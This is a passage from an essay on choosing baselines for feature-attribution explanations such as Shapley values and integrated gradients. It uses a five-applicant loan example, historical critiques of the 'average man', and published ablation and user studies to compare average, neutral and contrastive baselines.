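Because everyone has the same baseline, people can compare their explanations. Applicant 2 gets −10 for income and +8 for debt, and applicant 4 gets +20 and 0. Subtracting applicant 4's figures from applicant 2's gives −30 and +8, the same attributions applicant 2 would get with applicant 4 as the baseline. The match is exact only when the features that differ don't interact. For applicants 2 and 5, who also differ in housing, subtraction gives +38 for debt and −20 for housing, whereas comparing them directly with Baseline Shapley gives +36 and −18. That is close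 enough to be useful, but subtraction wouldn't work if each applicant had a baseline drawn from her own peers.

These advantages don't depend on medians and modes, though. Applicant 4's row would be just as public and repeatable if the lender used it for everyone, and it would be more useful to applicant 2 because the lender approved it. The case for using a typical row specifically rests on the evidence that people look for abnormal conditions. That evidence fits best when the outcome itself is unusual, as when a bank's fraud model flags one payment in a thousand and the customer wants to know what was odd about hers.

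## Whether the average example is realistic and neutral

Comparing a flagged payment with a typical one works best if the typical payment could really occur and the model's output for it is neutral, meaning a sensible zero point. Using medians and modes to define the typical payment doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Averages that don't fit together

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet built a typical case, the "average man", one measurement at a time, giving him the average height, the average weight and so on. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected that such a man was impossible because, as *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) summarises it, the averages of the different parts of the body were inconsistent with one another. Cournot compared this to averaging each side over many right-angled triangles, which generally won't produce a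 right-angled triangle.

Averaging each side of several right triangles separately may not produce a right triangle. Take triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5, then 12, 5 and 13, then 8, 15 and 17, with the longest side last. The mean sides are about 7.7, 8 and 11.7. These form a triangle, but the squares of the shorter sides add up to about 123, and a right angle would require about 136. The median sides are 8, 5 and 13, which form only a straight line because 8 + 5 = 13.

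Means preserve relationships that involve only adding and subtracting, but medians often don't. If the lender's table had another column for income minus debt, its values would be 16, 24, 20, 50 and 60, with a median of 24. The median applicant would then earn 40, owe 10 and have 24 left over, although 40 − 10 is 30. The means are consistent, since 48 − 14 = 34. Neither means nor medians reliably preserve ratios. The median ratio of debt to income is 0.2, but the median debt divided by the median income is 0.25. The mean ratio is 0.28, but the mean debt divided by the mean income is 0.29.

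### None of 4,063 airmen

The best-known evidence against the average man comes from the United States Air Force. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten that mattered for designing clothes. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most of the ten measurements, roughly a quarter to a third of the men qualified. Daniels then went through the measurements in order, dropping the men who weren't approximately average on each one.

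The last column below, which is not in his report, shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated, based on his counts for each measurement.

| Measurement added | Men still average | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
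| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Even the last two men weren't very average. Daniels looked at 100 measurements of one of them and found that only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

This result differs from Cournot's objection, although people often cite them together. Daniels's averages don't seem to contradict each other, as Cournot's do, and the relationships between the measurements made all-round average men more likely than if the measurements had been unrelated. Daniels found no such men because few people meet ten conditions at once. By the same test, almost any other combination of ten measurements would also be rare, including those of most of the real men in the survey. If the measurements jointly followed a bell curve, the exact average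 would be the most likely combination.

If no applicant matches the average example, that is only a weak reason to distrust it, because the training data may include many people who differ from it slightly in every direction. The average is more worrying if the data contain nobody similar to it.

### The applicant with no housing status

Categorical features can produce such a gap. If renting is coded as (1, 0, 0), owning as (0, 1, 0) and living with parents as (0, 0, 1), the medians can be (0, 0, 0), which matches none of the three categories. This happened with the eleven applicants in the earlier example.

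The model still returns a number for such a row, but the number may mean little. Suppose the lender counts debt once for people who live with their parents, as it does for owners. A programmer could implement this in two ways:

- multiply the debt by 2 × rent + own + parents
- multiply the debt by 1 + rent

Both versions give every possible applicant the same score, so the choice between them has no effect on anyone's loan. But an average example with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no housing status passes in the first version, with a score of 40 − 0 × 10 = 40, and fails in the second, with 40 − 1 × 10 = 30. Applicant 2 would therefore be 22 points below the baseline in the first version and 12 points below it in the second.

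No data could show which of the two scores is right, because everyone has some housing status. Training can't determine the right score either, because it fits the model's outputs only to the rows in the data. The model's output for an impossible row therefore depends on incidental things such as the type of model and how the software coded the categories.

### Rows that mix two people

A lender could avoid an impossible baseline by using a real row, such as a medoid. But Baseline Shapley also runs the model on rows that mix the applicant's values with the baseline's, and these can still be impossible. If the two differ on twenty features, there are roughly one million combinations, and only the applicant and the baseline are certain to describe real people.

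Suppose we compare a 24-year-old who has worked for 2 years with a real 60-year-old who has worked for 38. One of the mixed rows describes a 24-year-old with 38 years of experience. Using an average example aged 42 with 18 years of experience reduces the mismatch, but the mixed row still describes a 24-year-old with 18 years of experience, who would have started work at 6. Similarly, if the software switches the three housing columns separately, comparing a renter with an owner produces one row describing a person who both rents and owns, and another describing a person who does neither. Treating the three columns as one feature prevents this.

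In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a self-published working paper from July, Hentschel (2026) proposes using only real rows for comparison. This controls what the explanation compares the applicant with but, as he acknowledges, doesn't make the mixed rows realistic.

The mixed rows do no harm if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, because switching a feature then changes the score by the same amount in every row. If features interact, the attributions depend partly on the model's output for people who couldn't exist. Filling in values that typically accompany the applicant's other values reduces this problem, but it gives credit to features the model never uses, as Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example showed.

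### Averaged images and averaged activations

Averaging images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel produces a grey blur, because the strokes of different digits fall in different places. Hentschel tested such a blur on a network that recognises small handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. He took the network's average output as the neutral point and measured how far each reference's output was from it, adjusting for how much the outputs vary. The averaged image was 0.83 away, much closer than a black image at 2.13, but the average output for a random sample of 100 real images was only 0.27 away. A median image would be darker than the averaged one, since any pixel that is black in most of the images has a median of zero.

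Researchers also use averages as baselines inside neural networks, in a method called mean ablation. They replace a component's activation (the number it passes to later layers) with its average over many inputs and see how the output changes. This average can be just as unrealistic. Suppose a component's activation is +5 for half of the inputs and −5 for the other half, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 25, so the component gives later layers no information about the input. But the average activation is 0, so mean ablation changes the square to 0, which changes the output and makes the component look informative. Substituting the component's activation from another random input would leave the output unchanged.

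### The average applicant and the average score

An average example can be realistic without being neutral. The lender's average example is rejected with a score of 20, which is below both the threshold of 35 and the applicants' mean score of 30.

Cournot had already noted the reason for this apparent paradox. If a formula only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds them up, the result for the average inputs is the average result. This is generally false for other formulas. For example, the average of several numbers' squares is larger than the square of their average unless the numbers are all equal.

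The lender's formula isn't of the simple kind, because the effect of debt depends on housing. Take the version of the average example that uses means, which has an income of 48, a debt of 14 and rents. It also scores 20, and its 10-point shortfall from the mean score has two sources:

- The row is entirely a renter, although two applicants in five own. Owners get a bonus equal to their debt, since the formula counts it once instead of twice. Two fifths of that bonus on a debt of 14 would add 5.6 points.
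- The owners owe 20 and 30, much more than the renters, so the bonus is worth more to them than it would be on the mean debt. This accounts for the other 4.4 points.

Ignoring the relationship between debt and housing makes the average example less neutral as well as less realistic. In the explanations, the five applicants are on average 10 points better than the "average" applicant.

Independent features don't guarantee that the average example is neutral either. Hentschel uses a model that predicts (*x*₁ − 1)² + *x*₂, where the features are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prediction for the mean input is 1, but the mean prediction is 2. The difference comes entirely from the square, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

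In the loan example, the average example scores 20, which is also the median score. If there were only one feature, an odd number of rows, and a score that always rose with the feature, the median input would always have the median score. With several features, a match is luck. If the lender scored everyone by income minus debt, the average example would score 30, but the median score would be 24.

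### Putting the baseline on the threshold

Some researchers choose the baseline's prediction first and then look for a row that produces it. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines the neutral value as the output at which the user's decision changes. For the lender, that threshold is 35. The total attribution then shows how far an applicant is from the threshold, which is closer to what applicant 2 asked.

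Many rows score exactly 35, so Izzo and colleagues add a rule they call fairness: the baseline should be equally high or low on every feature. They pick a single number *p* between 0 and 1, then set each feature that raises the score to its *p*-quantile (the value below which a share *p* of the data lies) and each feature that lowers the score to its (1 − *p*)-quantile. Every feature has its worst value at *p* = 0 and its best at *p* = 1. If the score rises continuously in between, it must equal the neutral value somewhere. At *p* = 0.5 every feature is at its median, so for numerical features the average example is one of these baselines. It is neutral only if its score equals the neutral value.

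For a renter, interpolating between the five incomes and the five debts gives a neutral row at *p* ≈ 0.63, with an income of 50.7 and a debt of 7.9. Against this row, applicant 2 gets −20.7 for income and +3.7 for debt. These attributions add up to −17, matching the 17 points she was short.

That calculation holds housing fixed at renting. Izzo and colleagues' proof assumes that every feature varies continuously, but housing is a category. If housing followed the same rule, it would change from renting to owning at *p* = 0.6, because three in five applicants rent. The score would jump there from 31.2 to 39.6 and never equal 35.

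The proof also covers only networks with a single layer. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat the network as many single-layer pieces and search backwards from the output. This produces a set of baselines that they use together, so the lender no longer has a single row to print next to the applicant's. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

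Their tests on synthetic data and credit card defaults had mixed results. When they removed features one by one, the neutral baseline was the only one for which the network's confidence fell steadily to zero in every dataset. Confidence had to end at zero, though, because removing every feature leaves the baseline, which they had chosen to have a probability of 50%. They also retrained the networks without the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, the neutral baseline was best on the credit card data, but drawing references from the data was best on the synthetic data.

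### The nearest borderline case

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) also recommend a baseline on the decision boundary, but a different one for each input. It should be the boundary point closest to the input and lie within the range of the data. They worry that a straight line to a more distant point could cross the boundary several times, and integrated gradients would then mix slopes from unrelated parts of the model.

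To find boundary points, Morasso and colleagues' algorithm starts from an example and moves it towards a randomly chosen member of the opposite class. The steps get smaller as the predicted probability approaches 50%, and if the example crosses the boundary, the algorithm moves it back towards the class it just left. They tested this only with integrated gradients and only on synthetic data, which included simulated brain images.

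In their tests, the closest boundary point made all the attributions positive, which they see as an advantage because it makes the signs easy to interpret. The loan example suggests a drawback. For renters, the formula is income minus twice the debt, and the shortest route to the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Applicant 2 would need 3.4 more income and 6.8 less debt. Her attributions would be −3.4 for income and −13.6 for debt, a ratio of one to four. But every rejected renter gets the same ratio, since it depends only on the squares of the two weights. The explanation would reflect the lender's formula and contain almost no information about the applicant beyond her distance from the threshold. Her debt is below the median, but with this baseline it could never count in her favour.

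The closest point can also violate the requirement to stay within the data. Applicant 2 owes 6, so owing 6.8 less would give her a negative debt. If the baseline must be a renter who owes at least 4, the lowest debt in the table, the closest baseline has an income of 43 and a debt of 4. Her attributions become −13 and −4.

### Real applicants with ordinary scores

Hentschel replaces the single baseline with a group of real rows whose predictions are close to the mean prediction. His software takes a fixed number of the closest rows and shifts the selection up or down until its average prediction is as near to the mean as possible. Users can then pass these rows to SHAP as background data.

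With a group of two, the lender would use applicants 3 and 4, whose scores of 20 and 40 average 30. Neither score is very close to 30, but there is no better pair among the five applicants. Hentschel recommends reporting how neutral the group is and widening it where the data are sparse.

Here is what applicant 2 would learn from each of these comparisons, using Baseline Shapley and averaging when there are several rows:

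| Compared with | Score | Gap | Income | Debt | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average example | 20 | −2 | −10 | +8 | 0 |
| Threshold row, equal quantiles | 35 | −17 | −20.7 | +3.7 | 0 |
| Threshold row, closest within the data | 35 | −17 | −13 | −4 | 0 |
| Applicants 3 and 4 | 30 (mean) | −12 | −20 | +14.5 | −6.5 |
| All five applicants | 30 (mean) | −12 | −18 | +12.2 | −6.2 |

Both threshold rows show her 17 points short, but her debt helps her in one and hurts her in the other. Choosing a baseline with a neutral prediction fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features, so "put the baseline on the boundary" is an incomplete instruction.

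In the last row of the table, using every applicant also gives a mean score of 30 and, in this example, similar attributions, which raises the question of whether Hentschel's selection is needed. Hentschel replies that the full data include people with predictions far above and far below the mean, whereas each of his rows is close to neutral. He also points out that software often draws a random sample to save time, which makes the explanations vary. In the digit test, two random samples of 100 images agreed on only about 92% of the ten most important pixels. His selection gives the same result each time, but so does the average example, or the full dataset if the lender has the computing time to use it.

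### Whether neutral and typical are at odds

Hentschel claims that for nonlinear models neutrality and representativeness are "in direct competition", because the mean input needn't have the mean prediction. This shows that a typical row isn't automatically neutral, but "competition" suggests the stronger claim that making a baseline more neutral makes it less typical.

His own example is less discouraging than that. The single neutral point he tests is in a sparsely populated tail, but the input (−0.41, 0) also has a prediction of 2 and is less than half a standard deviation from the mean. The lender's equal-quantile row isn't extreme either, with income at the 63rd percentile and debt at the 37th.

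Real rows don't fully avoid the tension. In Hentschel's example, inputs with nearly average predictions tend to have a high *x*₂, with a mean of about 0.56 rather than the population mean of 0. Someone whose *x*₂ is exactly average for the population would therefore get −0.56 for it, because her *x*₂ is low compared with that of people whose predictions are nearly average.

The conflict becomes serious when the neutral point is a threshold that few cases reach. If a bank flags one payment in a thousand, a payment on the borderline is very unusual. A customer whose payment was compared with it would learn why hers was slightly more suspicious than another suspicious payment, and any features that made both payments unusual could get an attribution of zero. The ordinary payment is a better comparison for her, even though its score is far from the threshold. For Applicant 2, however, a comparison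 with a borderline applicant would be more informative than one with the typical applicant.

The neutral baselines also depend on the model. If the lender retrains its model, different rows fall on the threshold and different applicants have nearly average scores, so an applicant's explanation can change partly because she is being compared with someone else. The medians and modes stay the same until the data change. That makes the average example more convenient for comparing an old model with a new one, provided that both models can handle its combination of values sensibly.

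## What experiments on baseline choice have found

Five invented applicants can show that the baseline changes an explanation, but not how much this matters on real data. Most experiments on that question use an ablation test, in which researchers rank the features by their attributions, replace the top-ranked values with something uninformative, and measure how much worse the model performs. If the ranking is good, performance should fall quickly.

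### Six baselines on five datasets

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe as the first comparison of baselines for tabular data. They classified seven kinds of baseline by whether every row gets the same one and whether it stays the same between runs. Both are true of the average example. They tested all but the neutral baseline of Izzo and colleagues, which had no public code at the time.

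| Baseline | What it compares a row with | Same for every row | Same on every run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | a fixed value, such as zero | yes | yes | did well |
| Expectation | a random sample of training rows | yes | no | did well |
| Gaussian | the row itself with random noise added | no | no | did well |
| Blurred | the row with neighbouring features blended together | no | no | did well |
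| Uniform | random values from each feature's range | no | no | often close to a random ranking |
| Maximum distance | the row furthest away | no | yes | often close to a random ranking |
| Neutral | a row on the decision boundary | yes | yes | not tested |

The five datasets had between 1,993 and 50,000 rows and between 11 and 561 features. They covered card fraud, violent crime, spam, reoffending and motion-sensor readings. Haug and colleagues explained small neural networks with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP. The last two methods pass contributions backwards through a network. They used Kernel SHAP on a different type of classifier. In each test, they replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and tracked the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

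No baseline was best everywhere. Haug and colleagues suspect that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data, which would explain why uniform random values did badly. All six baselines did equally well on the fraud data, but a few features in that dataset carry much of the information and 99.8% of its rows belong to one class, so that result is weak evidence about how the baselines compare.

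The constant baseline that Haug and colleagues tested may have been an average example. They standardised the continuous features, so a zero in any of those features is its mean. (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes the same point about climate data, where a standardised zero is the long-term average.) However, Haug and colleagues give zero only as an example of a constant and don't state which value they used. If it was zero, the baseline was the mean row in the three datasets that have only continuous features. In the other two, the software stored categories as integers, so zero would stand for whichever category had that code. Either way, they didn't test a row of medians and modes.

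The constant and expectation baselines may also have done equally well because they are nearly the same comparison. In a linear model, using each row in a sample as the baseline and averaging the attributions gives the same result as using the sample's mean row. The networks had only one hidden layer, so they may have been nearly linear.

### A direct test of the median

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues at the bank Capital One did test a median baseline in *BASED-XAI* (2022), and they consider it more meaningful than zero for tabular data. They criticized the earlier study for drawing only 10 rows for baselines that rely on a sample, borrowing baselines from image processing, and using only one way of replacing features.

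Their own study covered three attribution methods and five datasets, one of them synthetic. Besides the median, they tried a sample of 50 training rows, the five rows nearest to the one being explained, and a sample of rows from the opposite class. For applicant 2, the opposite class would be the approved applicants. They replaced features with the median, a random value from the same column, or the most distant value.

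Their score is the area between the ablation curve and the curve for a random ranking, so higher is better. The local version ranks the features separately for each row, while the global version uses one ranking for all rows, based on the average size of each feature's attributions.

| Baseline | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest rows | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median | 0.081 | 0.109 |
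| Training sample | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The median came third out of four on both measures. It almost matched the top two on the global ranking but scored less than half as much as the training sample on the local one, the measure that matters for explaining a single prediction.

Hameed and colleagues don't explain this pattern. The zeros that a median baseline produces could account for it, but this is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how many attributions were zero. Someone who matches the median on ten of twenty features gets ten zeros, and the order of those ten features is arbitrary. These ties mostly disappear in a global ranking, because other people differ from the median on those features, which then get some credit. A sample of training rows produces far fewer exact zeros.

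The median baseline may also have scored low because it was badly built. The paper states that the median version of the ablation uses the most common category as the replacement value, but it doesn't state whether the median baseline did too. The networks received each category as a separate yes-or-no column, so taking the median of each column could have produced rows like the applicant with no housing status. This could matter for the German credit data, where 13 of the 20 features are categorical.

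Hameed and colleagues also added four columns of random numbers to each dataset, which a good explanation should rank near the bottom. In the spam data, these columns ranked higher with the median as the baseline than with the training sample or the opposite class. This is evidence against using the median, although it comes from one dataset and one attribution method.

### Newer tests with images and documents

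More recent experiments that include means or medians mostly use images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines, including images filled with the mean or median of each colour channel. Its deletion score measures how well a network performs after losing the pixels ranked as important, so lower is better. For one network, the scores were 0.5373 with zeros, 0.5369 with channel means and 0.5381 with channel medians. For another, they were 0.3275 with means and 0.3272 with medians.

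On these numbers, the choice of baseline hardly matters. However, Morasso and colleagues report that Leila Arras and her co-workers had earlier got better results with a mean image and with channel means than with zeros, which gave poor and unreliable results. Baselines with similar scores can also produce different explanations, and the maps for the toucan differed from baseline to baseline.

*DocXEval* (2026) tests LayoutLMv3, a model that processes a document's words, their positions and an image of the page. It measures how strongly the model reacts when a stand-in replaces one of these inputs. For the page image, the model generally reacted less to a mean image than to the other stand-ins. For words, a special masking token disturbed it least, and for positions, a vector of zeros disturbed it less than the padding value did. By this measure, an average was a good stand-in for only one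 of the three inputs. But a stand-in might disturb the model very little either because it is realistic or because it fails to remove the information.

### What an ablation score measures

The main difficulty with ablation is that the replacement value is itself a baseline. Applicant 3 owns her home, earns 40 and owes 20. Her income gets an attribution of zero against the average example. If a test replaces her income with the median, her score doesn't change, which seems to confirm the zero. If it uses applicant 4's income of 60 instead, her score rises from 20 to 40 and she gets the loan. A test can therefore favour explanations whose baseline resembles its replacement values, as happened when the MACEM experiments reset features to MACEM's base values.

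*Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined this problem for deletion tests and for insertion tests, which start from an uninformative input and add the features back. Its main finding is that the replacement value strongly affects which attribution method scores best. No replacement it tested both removed the information and kept the inputs realistic.

Replacing features with unrealistic values can make an explanation look better than it is, because the values themselves may cause the steep drop in performance. When Hameed and colleagues used the most distant values, performance collapsed almost immediately on some datasets. It sometimes fell below that of a model trained on shuffled labels, which has no real pattern to learn. They measured the area between that level and the part of each performance curve below it, among the features that seemed to matter. For local explanations, the area was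 0.024 with the most distant values, compared with 0.007 with medians and 0.008 with random draws.

Even with a realistic replacement, an ablation test uses only the order of the features. If we rank applicant 2's features by the size of their attributions, all five of her comparisons at the end of the last section put income first, debt second and housing last, so they would get identical scores. Yet the size of the gap varies, and one of the five counts her debt against her. She would see these differences in her explanation, but an ablation test can't detect them.

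The success of the Gaussian baseline, which is the explained row plus random noise, makes rankings like these look even less informative about the foil. One draw might compare applicant 2 with a renter who earns 33 and owes 5, which gives −3 for income and −2 for debt. Another might use a renter who earns 28 and owes 8, which gives +2 and +4. The signs depend on chance, and nobody would choose either row as a foil. The baseline can still do well in an ablation test because features the model is sensitive to tend to get larger attributions, whatever their sign.

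An ablation test is still useful for ruling out bad baselines. If a baseline's feature ranking does no better than chance, as often happened with uniform random values, the explanation probably has little to do with the model. For baselines that pass, the score can't show which one makes the comparison a person wanted. Haug and colleagues add that ablation tests don't account for interactions between features.

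Using a model with a known formula avoids the need to replace features, but the test still requires a baseline. *XAI-Units* chooses a baseline, then calculates the correct attributions for its test models from their formulas. Such a test can check whether a method correctly divides the gap between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, but not whether that baseline was the right choice.

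### One temperature and four questions

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, treat the variety of answers as an advantage. They used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100 and trained a network to look at one simulation's temperature map for a year and predict the global temperature averaged over all 80. To do this well, the network has to ignore the natural variation in any single simulation. They then explained its prediction of 15.4°C for 2022 against four baselines:

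| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Gap | Where the largest attributions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4 | mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

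The zero baseline explains why the Earth isn't at freezing point, which has to do with heat in the tropics and subtropics. The tropics matter much less with the 1850–1880 baseline, which explains how 2022 differs from the nineteenth century. Both are reasonable things to explain. The simulations supply the true temperature for 2022, which the prediction almost exactly matches, but they don't supply true attributions, so the experiment shows that the explanations differ but not that any of them is right.

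Two of the four baselines are averages, one using the medians for all applicants and the other the medians for owners only, and they give gaps of opposite sign. Calling a baseline "the average" is therefore ambiguous unless the cases included in it are also specified.

The comparison with 2025 also includes an informative near-zero attribution. The two maps differ in the eastern tropical Pacific, where the 2025 map shows a strong El Niño pattern, but the attributions don't highlight the region. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network has learned to treat El Niño as natural variation. If both maps had shown the same temperature there, the attribution would have been zero whatever the network had learned, and it wouldn't have supported that inference.

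They think classifiers have less need for several baselines because the classes already supply the contrast, so one baseline that carries no information about the class should be enough. The lender example suggests otherwise, since whether applicant 2's debt helps her depends on which of the two threshold rows is used.

Sarpong and Commey's advice on comparing attribution methods is more convincing. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline, so a researcher who gave each method a different baseline could mistake the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between the methods. They cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Differences in baseline may account for some of that disagreement.

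### Whether typical examples help users

The closest evidence from users concerns examples rather than attributions. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a network tries to recognise what people draw. When the network failed, some users saw normative explanations, which were typical drawings of what they had meant to draw. Others saw comparative explanations, similar-looking drawings of other things.

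People who saw the typical drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. The comparative examples didn't always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they exposed its limitations or surprised users.

This result seems to favour examples typical of the class the user wanted, not of the whole dataset. Someone who had tried to draw an avocado saw other people's drawings of avocados. The equivalent for applicant 2 is a typical approved applicant, not the average example, which is typical of all applicants and gets rejected. The study measured people's impressions of the system, and thinking more highly of a system just after it has failed isn't obviously a sign of a good explanation. An example that exposes a real limitation may be more useful.

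*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which participants explained misclassified digits and sketches by editing the images. The researchers compared these edits with the output of several algorithms, including the one that finds CEM's pertinent negatives. The algorithms looked for small changes, but people made larger, meaningful ones that brought the image closer to a typical member of the contrasting class.

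So people do seem to use typical cases as foils, at least for images and when the typical case has the contrasting outcome. It is less clear whether they do so for loans, since few applicants can picture a typical approved applicant the way most people can picture a good 3. In the lender's table, the two approved applicants owe 20 on average, so moving applicant 2 towards them would more than triple her debt, which would lower her score.

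*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a more recent user study, explains predictions by comparison with similar cases, so it doesn't test a typical case either. No published study seems to keep the model and the attribution method the same and vary only the baseline that users see. Such a study would be simple to run. Participants would see the same rejection explained against either the average applicant or a typical approved one, then say what would have changed the decision. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations tested competing methods against each other with users, so the gap isn't limited to baselines.

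## Choosing a different foil

No experiment has shown which baseline helps users most, so the choice has to start from the user's question. If applicant 2 wants to know why other people got a loan and she didn't, the lender can compare her with approved applicants. Methods for making this comparison differ in how many rows they use as the foil and who picks those rows.

### An average of single comparisons

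A reference distribution replaces the single baseline with many rows. Its attributions look harder to interpret, because they don't refer to any one case. But Merrick and Taly prove that they are just the average of the attributions against each reference row taken alone. If *R* is a row drawn from the reference distribution *D*, then

Aᵢ(*x*, *D*) = average over *R* of Aᵢ(*x*, *R*)

The proof is short. For any set of switched features, the method uses the average prediction for the mixed rows, one for each reference. Shapley values are linear, so the Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values. (The result doesn't hold for the variant that fills in missing features with values that typically accompany the applicant's other values.)

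Here is one single comparison in full, between applicant 2 and applicant 5, who earns 90, owes 30, owns her home and scores 60. Switching income to applicant 2's value takes off 60 points in any order, while the effects of debt and housing depend on which switches first:

| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of housing |
|---|---|---|
| Debt before housing | +24 | −6 |
| Housing before debt | +48 | −30 |
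| Average | +36 | −18 |

The attributions are −60, +36 and −18, which add up to the gap of −42. Doing the same for every row in the lender's table gives this:

| Applicant 2 compared with | Gap | Income | Debt | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | +6 | +10 | −4 | 0 |
| Herself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant 3 | −2 | −10 | +21 | −13 |
| Applicant 4 | −22 | −30 | +8 | 0 |
| Applicant 5 | −42 | −60 | +36 | −18 |
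| Average | −12 | −18 | +12.2 | −6.2 |

The last row is what SHAP would return with all five applicants as the background. It does not show that her debt counts against her in one comparison and in her favour in three.

### When the average hides the pattern

Merrick and Taly found a more extreme case in bike-sharing data. Their model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. When they compared this prediction with the whole dataset, the hour of the day had a mean attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest absolute attribution in over 60% of the comparisons with individual data points.

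Merrick and Taly then grouped the references that gave similar attributions. One group contained 27.6% of the references and had an average prediction of 28 rentals. Against this group, the hour's attribution was +140. Another group contained 10.5% of the references and had an average prediction of 375, and against it the attribution was −247. These groups are presumably the middle of the night and the rush hour. Nine in the evening is busier than the middle of the night and quieter than the rush hour, so the effects almost cancel. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the individual attributions before relying on their mean.

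The average example provides only one comparison, so it can't reveal a conflict like this. The median hour is around noon, so a user would learn how 9 p.m. differs from noon, but not that other hours would reverse the sign.

Sampling the references at random adds another uncertainty. With 100 references, the hour's attribution was −10, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval ran only from 0.0 to 5.1. Merrick and Taly calculate these intervals as the mean ± 1.96 × *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *N* individual attributions. A narrow interval shows that the mean is well estimated, but the individual attributions can still vary widely.

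### Three answers for the rejected applicant

Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for the explanation to choose the references. In their procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", the user formulates a contrastive question that picks out the references, the software approximates the attributions against them, and the explanation summarises the results along with their uncertainty. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay.

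They tried this on data from Lending Club, a loan company, using a model that predicts the risk of default. It gave a borrower with a high income a risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval. These are some of the attributions, where a positive figure raises the predicted risk:

| References | Mean predicted risk | Recently opened accounts | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
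| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The number of recently opened accounts matters most either way. But someone who saw only the first row would conclude that credit score, income and debt ratio had nothing to do with the rejection. The zero for the debt ratio is partly another case of cancellation. One group, about a quarter of all the references, gave it +0.04, while two riskier groups, together 29%, gave it −0.05 and −0.06. Limiting the references to accepted applications removes most of the comparisons with people who were also bad risks.

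For applicant 2, the choice looks like this:

| Compared with | Question | Gap | Income | Debt | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average example | How does she differ from a typical applicant? | −2 | −10 | +8 | 0 |
| All five applicants | Why is her score below the mean score? | −12 | −18 | +12.2 | −6.2 |
| The two approved applicants | Why is her score below the scores of people who got a loan? | −32 | −45 | +22 | −9 |

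The comparison with approved applicants is the closest to what she asked, because it is the only one that involves approval. It also shows that renting counts against her, which the average example hides. But the approved applicants scored 40 and 60, and she needed only 35, so the attributions explain a gap of 32 points when she was 17 short. Much of the −45 for income comes from applicant 5, who earns three times as much as she does.

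### Approved applicants who resemble her

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, object to using all accepted applicants as the foil because many of them have much better scores than the rejected applicant or are very different from her in other ways. A customer with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with long-standing customers who own their homes. Albini and colleagues instead use only the accepted cases nearest to her, so the explanation addresses why the lender rejected her when it accepted similar people.

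Their method finds the 100 nearest training rows that got the other decision. It measures distance in percentiles so that features with large numbers don't dominate. The lender has only two approved applicants, so suppose it uses just the nearest one, applicant 4. Applicant 2 then gets −30 for income, +8 for debt and 0 for housing. Housing gets a zero again because applicant 4 also rents, and choosing a foil that resembles applicant 2 makes such zeros more likely.

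Attributions also don't show in which direction to change a feature. Albini and colleagues add a sign for each feature, which shows whether the mean of the person's neighbours is above or below her own value. For applicant 2, the signs for income and debt both point up. The debt sign points up because applicant 4 owes more than she does, but following it would lower her score. Their experiments avoid this problem by assuming that people change only the features that count against them. A lender that printed the signs would have to explain that rule.

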